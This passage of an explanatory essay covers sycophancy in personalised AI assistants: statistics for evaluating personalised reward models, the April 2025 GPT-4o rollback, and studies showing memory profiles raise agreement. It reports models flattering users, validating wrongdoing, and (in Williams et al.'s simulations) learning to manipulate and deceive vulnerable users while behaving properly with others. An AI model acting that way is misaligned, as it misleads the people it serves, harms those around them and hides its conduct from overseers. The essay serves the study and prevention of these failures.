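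The test should continue in later sessions, after the novelty has worn off and some of her tastes may have changed. Repeating a few pairs shows how reliable her choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, and their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones. Excluding slight preferences makes the labels more reliable, but high accuracy then applies only to clear-cut cases. In a later session, she can also be asked whether she cooked the dish and would make it again.

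Finally, the researcher should test the system's accuracy and general ability with a profile in place. Spohn and colleagues changed only the style of replies, but their best method lowered Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 57.5% to 53.0%. Its score also fell by 10.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and by 14.1 points on a test of age bias. Spohn and colleagues describe such differences as generally small, but losses of that size could outweigh a nicer tone. Some of these checks should include preferences unrelated to the question. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) adds five irrelevant preferences to a request, with or without a relevant one.

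### How many people, and how many choices?

One person's choices say very little about whether a system works for that person. If a reward model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 15 comparisons and $p$ near 0.5, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/15} = 0.13$, or 13 percentage points. A model that gets 10 of Mara's 15 choices right has a measured accuracy of 67%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 85%, so the model could be worse than guessing or as good as Mara's own consistency allows.

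Researchers therefore have to pool results across users. But 15 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 15 people, because a system that suits Mara once will probably suit her again. With $N$ users and $m$ comparisons each, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]},$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results from one user are. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the true success rate typically varies by about 16 points from one user to another. For 100 users with 15 comparisons each, the standard error is then 2.0 points, and treating all 1,500 comparisons as independent would wrongly give 1.3.

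Suppose users really choose the personalised reply over the generic one 55% of the time. The table shows how many users a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level, again with $\rho = 0.1$.

| Comparisons per user | Users needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 15 | 126 | 1,890 |
| 50 | 93 | 4,650 |

Even with unlimited comparisons from each person, the study would need about 80 people.

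In practice, $\rho$ is unknown, but researchers can allow for it simply by resampling whole users. They draw users at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result with all of each drawn user's comparisons included. They repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the results to form the confidence interval. *PairPref* (2026) similarly resamples related situations as complete pairs. If many users answer the same requests, the analysis should allow for that overlap too.

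Comparing two reward models on the same choices is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose a personalised and a pooled model disagree on 150 of 1,500 pairs, and the personalised one is right on 85 of those. Its lead is 20 pairs, or 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points before allowing for clustering. Many published gains on real people's choices are about this size, so a study with 1,500 test comparisons can't reliably distinguish them from zero.

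Personalisation may also help some people much more than average, but picking them out afterwards is risky. If 200 users have no preference between the personalised and generic replies, about three or four will still choose the personalised one at least 12 times out of 15 by chance. To show that the system helps the users who chose it that often, the researcher has to invite them back for new comparisons.

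## When pleasing a user and serving a user come apart

When Mara picks a recipe without coriander, her choice shows which recipe is better for her, because nobody knows better than she does what she likes to eat. Her choice is a less reliable guide when she asks the assistant whether she was wrong in a quarrel with her flatmate about the washing-up, and prefers the reply that says she wasn't. She is sincere, and a study like PRISM-X would count her choice as a success for the assistant that gave that reply. But if she was at fault, the reply has pleased her and made the quarrel harder to mend.

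Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is a particular danger for personalised assistants because they are trained to find out what one person likes.

### What a choice can express

| What Mara expresses | Example | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about style | "Keep it short" | Follows it |
| A belief | "Rinsing raw chicken makes it safe" | Corrects it, briefly |
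| A momentary want | A furious message to her flatmate | Helps, and may ask whether she wants to send it tonight |
| A considered goal | Staying on good terms with her flatmate | Mentions it when the furious message would damage it |

Mara can hardly be wrong about how long she likes replies to be, but she can be wrong about rinsing the chicken, which spreads bacteria around the sink whatever she prefers. She may want the furious message at eleven at night and regret it at breakfast, but she would probably still want to get on with her flatmate after thinking it over.

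A preference pair stores all of these the same way, as a chosen reply and a rejected one. If Mara picks a short answer that doesn't challenge her belief about chicken, we can't tell from the pair whether she liked the brevity or the agreement. Even style isn't entirely separate from accuracy, as the losses from Spohn and colleagues' style changes showed.

### From approval to flattery

A developer can train a flattering model without intending to. Suppose users who see an honest reply and a flattering one pick the flattering one 55% of the time. Training exaggerates this small majority, as it did with the short answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that flattered half the time before training flatters 88% of the time afterwards.

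Personalisation can make flattery worse. When a reward is pooled across users, people who dislike flattery offset those who enjoy it. If one user picks the flattering reply 70% of the time, a policy trained on a reward fitted only to that user would flatter them almost always.

An assistant might also change what she wants. Let $u_t$ stand for Mara's tastes at conversation $t$. A developer who rewards the assistant for her satisfaction over many conversations is maximising

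$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t, u_t)\right], \qquad \text{where } u_{t+1} \text{ depends on } u_t \text{ and } y_t.$$

The sum rises if the assistant's replies adapt to Mara's tastes, but it also rises if her tastes shift towards what the assistant already suggests. Suppose she is hard to please, and good recipes earn 0.6 at each of ten dinners, a total of 6. An assistant that keeps suggesting ready-made sauces earns 0.3 at each of the first three dinners, until she gets used to them, and 0.9 at each of the other seven, a total of 7.2. The sauces therefore score higher on the objective. She is worse off by her original tastes but better off by her new ones, and the formula doesn't determine which should count.

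Methods that score one reply at a time, such as DPO, don't directly reward a model for accepting a lower rating now to get a higher one next month. But repeated rounds of training can have a similar effect to such a reward. If Mara gets used to praise and starts to mark criticism down, the next round trains the model on those marks. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that self-distillation maximises a user's hidden reward, but they assume that reward is fixed, so their argument doesn't cover this case.

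In 2024, Williams and co-authors trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users where this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the problem hard to detect. The researchers designed the vulnerable users, so the study shows that such training can go wrong, but not how often it would in a real product.

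### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The following spring, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after finishing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several rewards, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

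An invented example shows how a change in weights can tip the balance. An honest reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. If approval has weight $\lambda$, the honest reply leads by

$$(1.0 + 0.2\lambda) - (0.4 + 0.8\lambda) = 0.6\,(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the lead is 0.3, and a policy with $\beta = 0.1$ that started at 50–50 gives the honest reply 95% of the time. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the lead is −0.3, and the same policy gives the flattering reply 95% of the time. Behaviour can reverse without approval becoming the only reward, or even a very large one.

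Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares it with the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions more and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

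The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. A study that rates replies with the reward model that shaped them has the same weakness. A written rule didn't prevent the fault either. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited such sycophancy.

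OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI's account doesn't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't report a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward. The account does show that developers can't rely on users to reject a sycophantic model in a short trial.

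### Does knowing the user make it worse?

OpenAI also wrote that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 requests each.

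The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which the forum had decided that the person had behaved badly. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile extracted from them. GPT-4o judged a reply sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the person had done something wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample of 300 replies.

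| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% increase the paper reports for Gemini is in percentage points, so its rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. With a profile in the prompt, Gemini in effect told about three quarters of these people that they had done nothing wrong.

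It is less clear that information about the person caused the rise. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the user's history. Unrelated conversations generated by another model also raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A useful further control would keep the instruction but supply a stranger's profile. If the rate still rose to 75%, the instruction would explain the rise, rather than information about the student.

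The researchers also had Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies on ten political subjects, such as immigration and taxes, without asking them to write from the student's point of view. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the better a model could infer a student's politics, the more closely its explanations matched them. When the student rated the inference very accurate, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when the model could infer nothing.

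The study covers students at one stage of life, and the researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial products directly. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, GPT-5.1's result shows that a profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable, although the model found no fault in 41% of cases even without a profile.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chatted live with an AI about a conflict in their own lives. Some used a sycophantic version and others a non-sycophantic one. The table shows the differences between the two groups' answers, in points on the rating scales, adjusted for traits such as personality and attitude to AI. The standard errors range from 0.09 to 0.14.

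| What participants rated | Effect of the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.06 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.51 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.30 |
| Moral trust in it | +0.31 |

People gave higher quality ratings to the version that left them less willing to make up with the other person. A developer who trained on either those ratings or willingness to return would have reinforced that version, even though willingness to return might seem a better measure of lasting satisfaction.

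The experiment measured intentions, not whether anyone repaired a friendship or came to depend on the AI, and it tested sycophancy in general rather than personalisation. Jain and colleagues show that memory can increase agreement, and this experiment shows that agreement can change what people intend to do, but neither study followed people for months with an assistant that remembered them. Lasting dependence on a personalised assistant is a reasonable worry, but these studies don't show that it happens.

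Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these two subjects as exceptions. In both, a user can't easily find out that a reassuring answer was wrong, whereas someone given a bad recipe can find out by cooking it.

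### Who should set the limits?

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk, who later led the work on PRISM, and co-authors, proposes three tiers of control over personalisation. Governments, alone or together, set restrictions that nobody can change. Providers add their own restrictions and requirements, and users adapt the assistant within those limits. The argument for the outer tiers is that some harms of personalisation fall on people other than the user. Mara's flatmate has an interest in what the assistant tells Mara about the quarrel, but doesn't contribute to Mara's reward.

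This arrangement leaves open how tight the bounds should be. A provider that forbids every reply a user might regret would treat adults like children. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands, and favours AI that more people can understand and help shape. Supporters of user autonomy can add that a provider knows little about Mara's life and has commercial interests. If she wants to send the furious message, she may have good reasons that she hasn't mentioned.

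The argument from autonomy is strong when the preference is Mara's own and she bears most of the consequences, as with coriander. It is weaker if the assistant helped create the preference. If a year of its praise has led her to dislike criticism, deferring to that dislike partly means deferring to the company that trained the assistant. Respecting her autonomy would then require limiting the assistant's influence on her as well as doing what she asks.

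Other critics doubt that preferences are the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences don't capture everything people value. It proposes aligning an assistant with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. We already judge people in many roles this way. A good cookery teacher tells a pupil that the chicken is undercooked, even if the pupil would rather hear praise, and a good editor points out a manuscript's faults.

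Role standards explain why Mara's taste should decide the garnish but not the safe temperature of the meat. They are harder to apply when people disagree about the role. Some users want a general-purpose assistant to act as a frank adviser, and others as a friend who takes their side. People negotiating a standard would have to choose between these roles or let each user choose, and letting users choose would make the standard depend on individual preferences again. Preferences still seem the right evidence for taste, but poor evidence for what is true or what a user owes other people.

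### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

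What the model learns about a user can change some parts of its behaviour more easily than others.

| Kind of rule | What can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firm boundary | No request from a user or developer | Exposing private personal information |
| Stronger default | An explicit request | Approaching questions objectively |
| Weak default | Cues from the context | Length and tone |

This largely matches the difference between style and belief. The model can infer from Mara's behaviour that she likes short replies. It can argue for one side of a political question if she asks it to, but not merely because it predicts she would like that. Jain and colleagues observed a mild form of the latter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults, with firm limits only where needed to protect people.

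The Spec also has a new section on memories and other context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes in detail. The model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference, and should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. If Mara asks for a curry with coriander for her father, the request takes priority over her profile. Information that suits a private reply may be wrong for another audience. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

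The furious message to the flatmate is a harder case, because a momentary want conflicts with a goal. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval", but also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may point out that Mara could regret an angry email and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. So it can bring up the friendship, and if she still wants the message, it should normally write it.

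This is a sensible compromise for a single message, but it gives less guidance on a profile entry such as "wants me to take her side". Mara may have said this once about her landlord, or she may have made it a standing request. Either way, her question about the washing-up may call for an honest answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach what to do in difficult cases. The Spec is also a statement of aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

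### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The failure of the GPT-4o update shows that shared rules need tests that can block a launch. OpenAI promised in 2025 to include sycophancy evaluations in its launch process and to let behaviour problems stop a release even when A/B results look good. For personalised models, a test based on the experiment by Jain and colleagues could pose the same question with and without the user's profile and check whether the verdict changes. The wording may differ between users, but facts such as the safe cooking temperature of chicken must stay the same. A model that flatters everyone equally would pass this comparison, so the test also needs an absolute standard. GPT-4.1 Mini found no fault in 73% of the advice cases before it had any context.

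For some questions, the assistant can leave the profile out. Gemini's rate of sycophantic advice was 45 points lower without context than with a memory profile, the largest effect of any safeguard considered here. The answer loses little if the profile contains only tastes in food and the question is about a quarrel. But personal history can be relevant to advice. If Mara has described the flatmate as threatening, an answer that ignores this could be dangerous.

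A separate reward for accuracy would stop approval from compensating for a false statement. In the GPT-4o example, a large enough $\lambda$ always lets the flattering reply win. A developer could instead give a reply its personal reward only if it passes an accuracy check:

$$R_u(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y,u) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check,} \\ -c & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the penalty $-c$ is lower than any personal reward. The check has to apply to each reply, not to the average. If a model deceives 2% of its users every time and is accurate with the rest, its average accuracy is 98%.

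The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. OpenAI believes that its main reward had been restraining sycophancy, and in Kongsilp's simulated shop, models that learned from true outcomes kept their gains far longer than one that judged its own attempts. Neither case tested a separate accuracy reward against flattery. The method also needs claims that can be checked. It can deal with Mara's belief about chicken, but reasonable people may differ on whether she was wrong about the washing-up.

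Filtering harmful feedback has had mixed results. Correcting a few hundred complaints about justified refusals greatly improved how the smaller WildReward model scored harmful requests. But in simulations by Williams and co-authors, using a language model to filter out problematic replies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation. A filter removes only what it detects, and training then reinforces the remaining replies that are rated highly. Developers should therefore examine highly rated replies that passed the filter, especially those to users who seem distressed or unusually trusting.

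Profiles that users can inspect and edit help them correct mistakes, as the LAPS workers' checks showed. Jain and colleagues propose showing the profile at the top of the chat, indicating which details shaped each reply, and letting users reduce the degree of personalisation. They didn't test whether these features reduce sycophancy. An accurate entry can still do harm. If Mara's profile correctly records that she finds criticism upsetting, she has no reason to delete it, and the assistant may hide her mistakes to avoid upsetting her. The entry would be safer if it specified how, rather than whether, to deliver criticism (for example, "gently, one point at a time").

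Asking users to judge a reply later helps address the gap between what they want in the moment and their considered goals. After the withdrawal, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but its posts include no results from doing so. The choice of question matters as much as the delay. Since people who received sycophantic replies were more willing to use the AI again, measuring retention could reward flattery. A developer would learn more by asking Mara a month later whether she followed the advice, how it turned out, and whether she would now want a different answer.

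Few users will reply to such questions, and a friendship can recover or fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so delayed answers are better for comparing two versions of a model than for scoring a single conversation. If each version had 1,000 users, and 60% of one group had made up with the other person against 55% of the other group, the difference would be a little over two standard errors. The developer would have to assign users to the versions at random and follow up those who stop using the assistant, since they may be the ones it served worst.
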